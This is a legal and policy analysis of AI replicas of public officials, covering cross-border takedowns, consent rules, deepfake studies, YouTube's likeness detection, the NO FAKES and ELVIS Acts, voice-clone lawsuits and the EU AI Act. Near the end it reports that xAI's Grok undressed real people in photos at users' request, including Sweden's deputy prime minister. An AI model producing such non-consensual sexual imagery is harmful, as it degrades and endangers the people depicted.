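If Moen were a minister in India and the comedian lived in Texas, an Indian judge who objected to the song could order the platform to block it in India. Whether the judge could order its removal worldwide has been in dispute since 2019, in another case that Ramdev brought.

Ramdev wanted Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove videos based on *Godman to Tycoon*, a book about him that the Delhi High Court had already restrained as apparently defamatory. The platforms were willing to block the videos in India, but Ramdev wanted them removed worldwide. According to Barata's summary, *Ramdev v. Facebook, Inc. (2019)*, Justice Prathiba Singh held on 23 October 2019 that Indian courts can order worldwide removal of illegal material uploaded from India. She reasoned that such material had spread from India across the platform's whole network,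 so the platform should remove it from all of it. For videos uploaded abroad, she required only a block in India.

Under that ruling, the platform's duty depends on where the comedian uploaded the song. The platform would have to remove the song worldwide if it was uploaded from Mumbai, but would only have to block it in India if it was uploaded from Texas.

Facebook appealed within days. The two appeal judges admitted the case at once, remarking that no court had yet decided the issues. They refused to suspend the order but protected Facebook from contempt proceedings for not complying with it, Bar and Bench reported. Google and Twitter appealed too. In February 2025 the court postponed all three appeals because the platforms' lawyer was unavailable, according to the order by Palli (2025) in *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*. When Ramdev sued over AI-generated videos a year later, more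 than six years after the ruling, Meta's lawyer pointed out that the question was still undecided, and Ramdev limited his request to India instead of relying on the ruling.

### Taking a foreign judgment to America

If Moen wins damages in Delhi, she may need an American court to collect them from the comedian. In 2010 Congress made this difficult with *111th Congress Public Law 223*, known as the SPEECH Act. It was a response to "libel tourism", in which people sued American writers in countries with stricter defamation laws.

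Under the Act, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment would have in that case, or an American court would have found the speaker liable anyway. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also have met American standards of due process. Goldman (2010), in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*, explains that the person seeking enforcement has to prove all this. If the judgment is against a platform, that person must also show that it is consistent with Section 230.

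The Act would stop Moen from collecting damages for the song, since no American court would have found the comedian liable. She might well collect for the fake confession, because a knowingly fabricated admission of bribery meets even the American test for defamation. The remaining dispute would be about jurisdiction, and someone who posts such a video two days before an Indian election has plainly aimed it at India.

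Moen could not easily avoid the Act by suing over her personality rights. The Act's definition of defamation includes similar claims that speech is false, has damaged a reputation or has presented someone in a false light. A judgment under Denmark's proposed rule might fall outside that definition, because the rule requires neither falsity nor damage. PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §4102* notes that the Act does not change how courts treat foreign judgments that are not about defamation. Enforcement of those judgments depends largely on state law, which typically covers money awards and lets judges refuse enforcement on public policy grounds.

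Section 230 can also block a foreign order to remove a clip worldwide from being enforced in the United States. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. A federal judge in California then held that, because of Section 230, Google did not have to obey the order in the United States. The ruling did not rely on the SPEECH Act, because the case did not involve defamation.

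None of this prevents an Indian judge from penalising a platform in India, where large platforms have staff and revenue. These platforms therefore usually obey a local order by blocking the clip only in that country.

### Blocking by country

A platform blocks a clip in India by estimating each viewer's location, mainly from their internet address, and withholding the clip from people who appear to be there. Viewers can get round this by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. Most people will not bother, so a block in India would keep the fake confession from most of Moen's voters. It would do less to protect her reputation among foreign investors or Indians living abroad.

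In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice allowed worldwide orders in Glawischnig-Piesczek, but held in Google v. CNIL that EU law does not require Google to apply a successful delisting request outside the EU. SFLC.in (2019), which took part in the Google case, discussed both rulings in its analysis of the Ramdev judgment.

Suing across borders is much easier within the EU. If Moen were an Austrian minister and the maker of the fake confession lived in France, she could sue in Austria for all the harm, and French courts would normally have to enforce the judgment. They can refuse if enforcement would manifestly breach press freedom, as the Court of Justice held in 2024 after Spanish courts had awarded Real Madrid damages against the newspaper Le Monde.

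Country blocks can also produce inconsistent results under the 2019 Ramdev ruling. If a viewer in Mumbai downloads the Texan's song through a virtual private network and reposts it, the new copy counts as an Indian upload. The platform would have to remove that copy worldwide, while the original would stay up everywhere except India.

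## Can a consent rule govern replicas made by people who never ask?

A consent-based regime makes a replica unlawful unless the person shown has agreed to it, subject to a list of exceptions. It works best when the official can find the maker, and the maker wants permission and has something to lose by going ahead without it. An advertising agency fits that description because it has an address and assets and would rather pay a famous person than fight one in court. The agency that imitated Bette Midler, for example, asked her first.

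People who make harmful replicas of officials rarely ask for consent. Nobody has publicly identified the makers of the fake Mark Carney advertisement that Judy Skene saw. The impostor who copied Marco Rubio's voice had no reason to ask permission. Comedians and rival campaigns are easy to find, but they will not ask because they expect to be refused.

A consent rule can apply to people who never ask for consent, just as burglary law applies to people who enter without permission, but it has to work through complaints, removals and lawsuits. The rule helps an official there because she has to prove only that a clip is a replica and that she never agreed to it, not that it is damaging or deceptive. How much this helps depends on who the makers are and whether complaints get results.

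### Who makes political replicas?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many political replicas come from makers a court could reach. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, described in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024), records the source of each fake separately from the person who shared it, along with its target and apparent purpose. But its coders look for fakes by following links from news reports and popular posts, so they find the ones that became well known. At first they also left out audio-only fakes, such as the Biden robocall. The database is useful for studying particular cases, but not for estimating the proportion of all political replicas that come from makers a court could reach.

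*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examined posts on three platforms during the whole campaign. Most prolific deepfake sharers had modest followings, and deepfake posts drew fewer views than other posts. People who shared only a few mostly meant no harm, but several of the busiest accounts mainly shared defamatory or conspiratorial deepfakes. Six months later, 13.8% of the deepfake posts on X had disappeared, nearly the same rate as other posts, so X does not seem to have singled them out. The owner of a small hostile account has little money or reputation to protect and can open another account in minutes.

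Other makers are identifiable and have budgets. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) described AI-generated advertisements that a conservative nonprofit released against a Senate candidate in Texas. In September 2026, an X account in a personal name posted a video in which Vice President JD Vance seemed to ask for "another chance" and say that "things are bad". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) found that the video was made with AI, although Vance had asked for another chance at a summit.

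A consent rule could be enforced against a campaign group, which has donors and a bank account. But the group is arguing about a candidate, and American courts protect that kind of speech most strongly. For officials, then, the rule would be easier to enforce against the speakers who most need protection from it than against fraudsters who steal people's savings. Higher penalties would make this worse, because they would further deter campaign groups but fraudsters still would not pay them.

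### Models that anyone can download

A maker who expects a commercial service to ask about consent can avoid the service. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted downloadable image models that people had built to depict particular individuals. Most of the builders used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large open-weight image model unchanged and trains a small add-on file to steer it towards one person's appearance. According to online guides, this took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

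Researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The models came from 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975. The researchers also labelled by hand about 2,000 likeness models from two popular model families on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and judged that 96% depicted women.

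The study counted models and downloads, not the images people made with them. It also provides little direct evidence about officials. Of the 100 most popular models, two covered groups of people and the rest depicted actors, musicians, adult performers and internet personalities. No politicians were listed among them. The study matters here because it shows that a maker needs only 20 photographs, and any minister has that many online.

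The sites' own rules provide a small test of whether requiring consent works. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, yet it hosted almost 200 likeness models, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model there built to break that rule. The difference is probably due to how hard each site looked for violations.

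Civitai stopped accepting models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, so the count no longer describes the site. But the models people had already downloaded still work on their own computers, and complaints cannot get them removed.

### Sexual images of parliamentarians

Officials' claim to a strict consent rule is strongest for sexual images, because nobody needs a realistic sexual image of a minister to criticise the minister's policies. The obvious counterexample is the Otto Mühl painting that the European Court of Human Rights protected, but no viewer could have mistaken it for a record of real events.

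In July 2026, Shultz searched 160 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of EU countries' national parliaments (*Who Gets Deepfaked?*, 2026). The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After adjusting for age, prominence and other factors, women's odds of being linked to it were 33 times men's. Women who were ministers or party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names, and only the seven that happened to match real adult performers returned results.

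"Exposure" here includes actual deepfakes, as well as pages that put a link to a nudifying app beside a member's biography and search results for pages that no longer exist. Eight of the nine men appeared only in such search results.

Members in countries with deepfake laws were no less exposed than others. Shultz blames weak enforcement, which is plausible, but five days of data are not enough to confirm this. Countries with the worst problem may have legislated first, and many of the images may be older than the laws. Action against the websites had a more visible effect. Shortly before Shultz published, the Manhattan district attorney seized eight of them, which ended the exposure of 19 members. But Google was still returning 47 records from another seized site more than a month after it closed.

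### Do complaints work?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X responds to complaints. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They then reported half for copyright infringement and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 within three weeks.

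The audit was small and covered one platform. The pictures averaged only eight views each. But the posts were otherwise almost identical, so the difference between 25 removals and none is hard to explain except by the legal force of a copyright notice.

In the audit's pilot tests, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even from the same account, which is a problem for officials who want every copy gone. X also acted on copyright claims from people the researchers had invented, along with their jobs and street addresses. A platform that complies with legal notices this quickly will also comply with many false ones.

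Copyright rarely helps an official, because a photographer or broadcaster usually owns the footage. Copyright notices also don't work everywhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts removed only 4% of reported links to intimate images within 48 hours. Most of the reported sites were small.

American law on intimate images has changed since those studies. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. A violation can cost $53,088, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Victims still have to find the images themselves and start again when the images reappear elsewhere. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces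 the Act, invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and websites and found a way to report such images on all but one, Apple's App Store. This is progress, but having a form is little evidence that a platform acts on reports. X already had a form in 2024, and repeating the audit would show whether it now acts on the reports it receives.

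Some makers move to other sites when one closes. In 2025 the website MrDeepfakes closed a week after it became clear that Congress would pass the Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. People shared and requested more deepfakes on the forums after the closure, and some forums gained new contributors. The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and it predates the 48-hour duty, so it does not show that the duty fails.

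The Act covers only intimate images, so an American official who reports a fake speech to X still relies mostly on the company's own policies, as the women in the unsuccessful half of the audit did.

### What a refusal can do after publication

A consent rule is still useful against a maker who never asked, because the official can use the lack of consent against companies that, unlike the maker, have something to lose. Platforms are the main example, since a moderator can apply the rule quickly unless an exception might apply.

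A refusal can also cover edited copies that fingerprint matching would miss. It applies to the person's face and voice in every version, so it gives a platform a reason to search for the person instead of the file.

Finally, a refusal can support a suit against the tool's seller, as Pawan Kalyan's did in his Delhi case against two AI services. Such a seller is in business, earns money from the name and could easily have asked, so it meets the conditions that anonymous makers do not. The argument is weaker against a general-purpose tool, whose provider may never learn whose voice a customer has copied, and it does not work against an add-on file that somebody trained at home.

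### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube already runs a version of this system, though no law requires it. Its likeness detection tool looks for a person's face in new videos and lets that person ask for removal. YouTube developed it with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency.

According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), people enrol by giving YouTube a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube computes a numerical template of the face and compares each new upload with it once, but does not scan older videos. Matches go into a queue, where the person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim, or leave the video alone.

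YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026. A match does not guarantee removal. YouTube promised in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to protect parody and satire, even when they criticise world leaders. PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* (2026) lists other factors that YouTube weighs, including whether the video is realistic and whether it shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. These are good factors for judging a replica of an official, and most of them concern deception.

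Since August 2026, a likeness claim can block a video on YouTube. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that uploaders can dispute a claim on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; AI did not make or alter it; or the person does not appear in it. YouTube's announcement gave no timetable for reviewing disputes. During an election, how quickly YouTube reviews a dispute could matter more than which grounds it accepts.

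The main gap in YouTube's likeness detection tool is voice. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported the addition in September, while Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, described voice detection as still to come. Even a perfect voice search on YouTube would not have found the Rubio voicemails.

YouTube has published almost no results from its likeness detection tool. In Axios's *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), a YouTube executive said creators had asked the company to remove relatively few videos, because most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". In April, eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026) still described the number of removals as very small.

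Those results probably do not carry over to politicians. Officials would probably ask for more removals than creators do, because a senator gains nothing from a video that mocks her, while a creator may gain from a fan's video. YouTube would not tell Axios who was in the pilot, even when Axios asked about President Trump. Unless outsiders know how many removals officials request and what share YouTube grants, they cannot tell whether the company keeps its promise to protect satire.

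### Should officials have less control than private people?

The main argument for giving officials less control is that they have power over other people, who need to be able to criticise and mock them without permission. Courts in the United States, India and Europe already accept a version of this argument. A general right to refuse replicas would let an official block even an accurate dramatisation of her record, unless it fell within an exception.

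Officials are also well placed to use such a right because they have staff and often lawyers. The maker of a joke usually has neither and may delete it after receiving a threatening letter. In Raghav Chadha's case, the judge left online most of the items Chadha had complained about. A platform deciding alone, and facing penalties only for leaving things up, might well have removed them all. Senator Ted Cruz's objection to the NO FAKES Act reflected the same fear of excessive removal.

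Even a narrow law such as the Take It Down Act can give an official far more control than an ordinary citizen has, if the official can influence the agency that enforces it. According to Indicator, President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he was "going to use that bill for myself too", saying nobody was treated worse online. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the law's short deadline and large fines push platforms to remove first and "ask questions never". She also expects enforcement to favour platforms close to the administration.

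The argument for more control starts from the damage a fake official can do. People may obey a fake governor who orders an evacuation or announces a bank closure, which a fake singer has no authority to do. If this happens often enough, they may also stop obeying the real governor.

The harm from a false evacuation order is a good argument for a law, but a poor one for making the law depend on the official's consent. The order would harm the people who obey it just as much if the governor had agreed to the recording or had died the day before. Protection of the public's interest in authentic orders should not depend on whether the governor chooses to complain.

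Officials should have the same control as anyone else over replicas of them in sexual images and advertisements, because holding office gives nobody a better reason to copy them for those purposes. They should have less control over replicas used in commentary on public business. Protection against replicas that give false orders should belong to the public.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes are possible, an official caught on a genuine recording can also benefit by dismissing it as a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

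*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians in a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent, and this held for voters of different parties. The tactic worked less well against video, according to Williamson's summary, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. In one experiment, a fact-check wiped out the gain. The result for video may not last, because video generators have improved a great deal since the journal put the study online in February 2024.

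In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, claimed that AI had produced a recording in which he and two other men shared damaging views on the country's 2018 revolution. Investigators showed that the recording was genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his denial and to a real deepfake, and found that the denial fooled fewer people.

Some denials are too vague to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but did not identify any of the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). He may well have been right about some of them, but viewers may apply such a vague claim to genuine footage.

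A denial can be useful even if few people believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander on trial for war crimes who calls a video fake may delay the case and force both sides to pay for experts.

A consent rule could give legal force to an official's false denial that a recording is genuine. Under the NO FAKES Act, an official could send a notice claiming that a genuine recording was an unauthorised replica, and the counter-notice procedure could then keep it offline for weeks. The penalty for knowing misrepresentation would deter some officials, though perhaps not one who expected to lose an election over the recording. YouTube addresses this problem with a dispute category for videos that AI did not alter, but it leaves the uploader to explain how the recording was made, which a whistleblower may not dare to do.

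One proposed solution is for cameras or publishers to digitally sign genuine recordings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake given that it has no signature and has passed a detector. Suppose, for illustration, that 9,000 of 10,000 recordings are genuine, and that a detector catches 80% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, 8,550 genuine recordings and 200 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has about a 2% chance of being fake.

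Now suppose that 90% of the genuine recordings carry a signature that no forger can copy. Nobody can plausibly deny that those are genuine. Among the unsigned recordings that pass the detector, 855 are genuine and 200 are fake, so the chance that one of them is fake rises to about 19%. The book describes this rise as a penalty for not signing.

An official's press office can sign every speech, which makes it easier to disown a fake. But the most damaging genuine recordings often come from an aide or a dinner guest with a hidden phone, who may leave off the signature to stay anonymous. Widespread signing could therefore make it easier for an official to deny the recordings that the public most needs to hear.

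### Other rules that could do the job

In August 2026 a minister in the Ontario government responded to the Carney scams by asking Canada's federal government to ban AI deepfakes and impersonations outright, according to SmarterArticles. Narrower rules do better, because a ban would not make the fraudsters any easier to find and, taken literally, would have stopped Jennifer Wexton from addressing the House in her own cloned voice.

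| Rule | Does it reach enough? | Does it avoid reaching too far? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Reaches makers with assets, platforms and tool sellers, but few fraudsters | Yes for sexual images and advertisements, no for political commentary |
| No deception | Reaches any convincing fake, with the same trouble finding makers | Mostly, if it also requires harm |
| No impersonation of an office | Reaches false orders, calls and messages, but few fake speeches | Yes |
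| Disclosure | Reaches honest makers, including officials themselves | Depends on the label |
| A right for the person deceived | Only if a company with money is liable | Yes, if limited to financial loss |

A rule against deception would make a replica unlawful if reasonable viewers would take it as real and it causes, or is meant to cause, a specific harm. This rule suits public clips of officials better than a consent rule does. In the imaginary case of Ida Moen, the comedian's song would be lawful and the fake confession to bribery would not. A deception rule would also cover misleading replicas that an official approves, which a consent rule misses. Whether Eric Adams's multilingual calls caused enough harm to count is debatable, but his consent would not by itself make them lawful.

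French law and the Danish bill already lean towards a deception rule, because they mostly leave obvious or clearly labelled fakes alone. Under such a rule, somebody has to judge what viewers would believe, which takes longer than checking for a signed licence. The rule would not make the makers of replicas easier to find, but it would still limit what an official could have removed.

A rule against impersonating an office works for private calls, which consent rules such as the NO FAKES Act mostly leave out. The United States already has one in section 912 of the federal criminal code. The FTC also has a civil rule against impersonating government bodies and businesses, and in September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to change the rule to deal with advertising systems that help impersonation scams spread. These rules are safe for satirists, because a comedian who parodies a minister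 is not trying to pass as the minister. They don't cover most fake speeches, because the person who posts one seldom claims to hold the office.

Disclosure rules cover honest makers that a consent rule doesn't restrict, such as a mayor's press office, and require them to tell the audience what it most needs to know, that a clip is synthetic. Fraudsters will ignore these rules, though. Mike Masnick argued on the blog Techdirt in August 2026 that the EU's marking rules address a threat that never really materialized and burden people who use AI properly. He was writing mostly about hidden marks in text, where his point is stronger. Disclosing a synthetic voice does very little harm to a mayor's office, but it can ruin a comedian's joke, so the rule should exempt clips that nobody would believe.

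The remaining option is to give a right to the person who was deceived, such as Judy Skene. Another Ontario woman, Deborah Friesen, lost $83,000 after seeing a similar video. SmarterArticles describes both cases and cites FBI figures for 2025 of 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, which cover all AI fraud, not only fake officials.

Such a right would help victims little unless they could also sue a company that took part. The best company to sue is a platform that accepted money to show the advertisement, because it dealt with the advertiser and could have checked who they were. A duty limited to paid advertisements would not affect ordinary posts or most satire. In the United States, Congress would probably have to amend Section 230 first. Judges would also have to decide how much of a victim's loss to attribute to the platform, since the advertisement itself accounted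 for only the first $350 of Skene's loss.

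## What does the law ask of companies that build replica tools?

A platform learns of a replica only after somebody posts it, while the model provider is involved earlier and is often easier to find than the person who made the replica. After the fake Biden robocall, the FCC penalised Steve Kramer and the telephone company that carried the calls, but neither of the rules it enforced applied to ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the voice. Lawmakers and judges have since begun to define the duties such companies have to the people their customers imitate.

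### Three tests for an unlawful tool

The NO FAKES Act would make some tools unlawful in themselves. Under the text that the U.S. Senate's Judiciary Committee approved, nobody could supply the public with a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

- It is primarily designed to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
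- The supplier, or somebody working with the supplier and with its knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

The authorisation can come from the person shown, whoever holds the rights, or "the law". The last option presumably covers replicas that the bill permits, so a company selling parody replicas of a president could argue that it needs nobody's permission.

Congress used almost the same tests in 1998 for tools that break copy protection. In 2004 a federal judge relied on them to stop 321 Studios from selling software that copied DVDs, even though the company argued that its customers were making lawful backups.

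The supplier of any other tool would have a safe harbour, so it would not be liable for the replicas its customers publish, either directly or for having helped them. The supplier of a forbidden tool would be liable only if it knew what the tool was or deliberately avoided knowing.

A general voice cloner, which copies the voice in any recording a customer uploads, appears to fall outside all three tests. Its designers had no particular person in mind, and it has many other commercial uses, such as audiobooks, dubbing and the clone that let Jennifer Wexton address the House. The marketing test would apply only if the company promoted it as a way to copy a particular person, such as a named senator. The safe harbour has no exception for a provider that knows what a customer is doing, so the company would owe the senator nothing under the bill even if it learned that somebody had used its software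 to fake her confession. It would be liable if it published a replica of her itself, for example in an advertisement.

Suppose a developer sells a voice model under the senator's name without asking her. Customers type any text and hear it in her voice. This model appears to meet all three tests, and a company selling it would owe her at least $25,000. Giving the model away would not avoid liability, because the bill covers anything made available to the public. If the developer renamed it "Voice 14", it might no longer meet the marketing test, but it would still meet the design test if she could prove that the developer had set out to copy her voice.

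The senator could also send a takedown notice to a site that hosts the model. But the site's duty to catch later copies applies only to replicas, so she would have to report the model again each time somebody uploaded it. A site whose main function is to distribute such models could not use the takedown safe harbour.

Many real products fall between these examples. An app might offer 500 voices, ten of which imitate senators. The bill does not define "product". If the whole app is the product, it probably falls outside the first two tests, but if each voice is a product, ten of them are unlawful.

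### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is narrower. It makes a company liable for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, if the company knows that the person has not authorised it. *The ELVIS Act*, an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that deepfakes could trigger liability under the Act even if nobody uses them commercially. That helps officials, since most fakes of them are not used to sell anything.

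Tennessee's law has no separate marketing test. A company that advertised a general voice cloner by promising customers a particular governor's voice might break the NO FAKES Act, but under Tennessee's law the governor would have to show that copying her was the tool's main purpose.

In the most prominent suit under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno, whose software generates songs from typed descriptions, in a federal court in California on 6 November 2026. The plaintiffs offered almost 50 recordings as examples, including some with a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's, according to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*. They also allege copyright infringement and a breach of Tennessee's common-law right of publicity. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's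 ELVIS Act*, expects the case to depend on the recordings, because a court can listen to them.

Suno makes songs of every kind, so it would be hard to show that its primary purpose is to produce Presley's voice. The plaintiffs may do better with another part of the Act, which covers anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice available to the public without permission. If a judge decides that Suno, not its customer, made the voice available, the provider of a general tool could be liable even though the tool clause does not cover it.

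### Companies that choose the voices

American judges have been more willing to let a case proceed when the company itself chose the voice. Lovo sells a subscription service that reads text aloud in artificial voices. In 2019 and 2020 its representatives hired two voice actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman, through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. According to the actors' complaint, Sage received $400 for what she was told were internal test scripts, and Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that Lovo promised to use only for research. They later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was offering Lehrman's voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

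In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) refused in July to dismiss the central claims. He held that the New York statute passed after Abigail Roberson lost her case over the flour posters, which bans the commercial use of a living person's voice, covers AI clones. Lovo argued that the state protected only dead people against digital replicas, because a 2021 amendment mentions only them. Oetken replied that New York's courts had already applied the older sections to computer-generated images of living people, so the legislature did not need to mention living people in the amendment. He also found that Lovo's use of invented names did not defeat the claims.

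Suits under this statute must be filed within one year of first publication, which would normally have been a problem for the actors. Oetken thought that software that keeps producing new clips in a person's voice might restart that period, but he left the question open. An official who discovers an old clone of her voice still on sale could make the same argument.

Copyright law helped the actors much less, because it protects a recording but not the voice in it. It also lets people imitate a recording closely if they do not copy the actual sounds. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that the contract and right of publicity claims went forward, while the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims did not.

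A company that sold a governor's cloned voice for narrating commercials would face much the same claim as Lovo did. But Oetken noted that the New York statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Lovo had not raised that defence, but a company that sold the same voice to political comedians certainly would.

In later cases, the company denies having copied anyone. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, says that the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates him. According to the federal order in *Greene v Google LLC et al* (2026), he alleges that Google trained on his recordings and that, whatever method it used, it made the host sound like him. He needs the training allegation for his claim under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which covers only a person's actual voice.

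Google had moved the suit to federal court, but on 23 July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). He reasoned that federal copyright law does not displace Greene's claims because they concern the voice the product generates, not the recordings that went into it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Google suffers another legal setback*). In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if all the facts it alleges were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

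Suno also faces a class action, led by the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery, who say that users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. Suno responds that a prompt is the user's act and that its software replaces artists' names with genre descriptions. A Massachusetts judge declined to dismiss the suit on 25 November 2026, but only because the plaintiffs had amended their complaint the day before, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

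The same plaintiffs also rely on an Illinois law about biometric data. They say that Suno measured singers' pitch and breathing while preparing its data, and that these measurements are "voiceprints" it needed consent to collect (Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*). If they win, an Illinois official might be able to object to a provider that measured her voice in training, even if nobody made a replica of her. Judges could also consider such arguments in suits by book narrators and others over the use of their voices to develop AI, which Google and Meta asked them in August to dismiss (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)).

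### Marking under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act covers whether people can find out that a clip is artificial, but not whether the person shown agreed to it. It divides the duties between the provider of an AI system and the "deployer", who uses it.

The provider must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and that software can detect them as artificial. This provenance marking can be a watermark, metadata or a label. It must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

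Under the EU AI Act, the deployer must tell the audience that a deepfake is artificial no later than when they first see or hear it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made material that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer need only disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work, for instance in the credits. This avoids most of the problems that Judge Mendez found with California's full-screen disclaimers.

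The duty to disclose falls on deployers, and somebody who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. A mayor's office that sends out calls in a cloned voice must disclose it. A private person who posts a fake clip of a minister as a hobby need not, though the clip should still contain the provider's hidden mark.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the deadline for the provider's marking duty to 2 December 2026 but kept the deployer's duty at its original date of 2 August, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). In the European Commission's original proposal, the extra time was only for systems already on the market before August. Both deadlines have now passed. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

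The Act leaves the technical detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in draft in December 2025 and March 2026. Under the drafts, providers should combine different kinds of mark, because metadata disappears when somebody records the screen, and a watermark embedded in the sound or picture survives more copying but can degrade. They should also offer a free way to check whether a clip came from their system. For deployers, the drafts propose a common icon and, for audio, a spoken disclaimer.

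### When a provider answers for personal data

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A provider that trains a model on a minister's speeches is the controller for that training. When a customer uploads the minister's voice to be cloned, the customer makes that decision, and the provider may be only a "processor", which follows instructions and has fewer duties. The provider becomes a controller if it keeps the recording to improve its own models or adds the voice to a library for other customers.

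The GDPR's exemption for household activities does not cover a company that supplies the tools for making a private clone.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered when a model itself contains personal data. It said that a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice cannot count as anonymous. A minister could therefore ask the provider to erase a model of their voice. A general model trained on thousands of speakers may count as anonymous if the chance of extracting any one speaker's data is insignificant. Like the NO FAKES Act, European data protection law thus treats models of a particular person differently from general models.

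### Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, became a test of European law before Article 50 applied. Around the turn of 2026, users of X asked it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results in public replies. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was among the people it depicted. X and xAI belong to the same group, so the model provider and the platform were in effect one company. This is unusual, and it made it easier for regulators to act.

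On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it released Grok's image features in the EU. In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under the GDPR, opened its own inquiry into the sexualised images. Neither proceeding has a legal deadline for a final decision.

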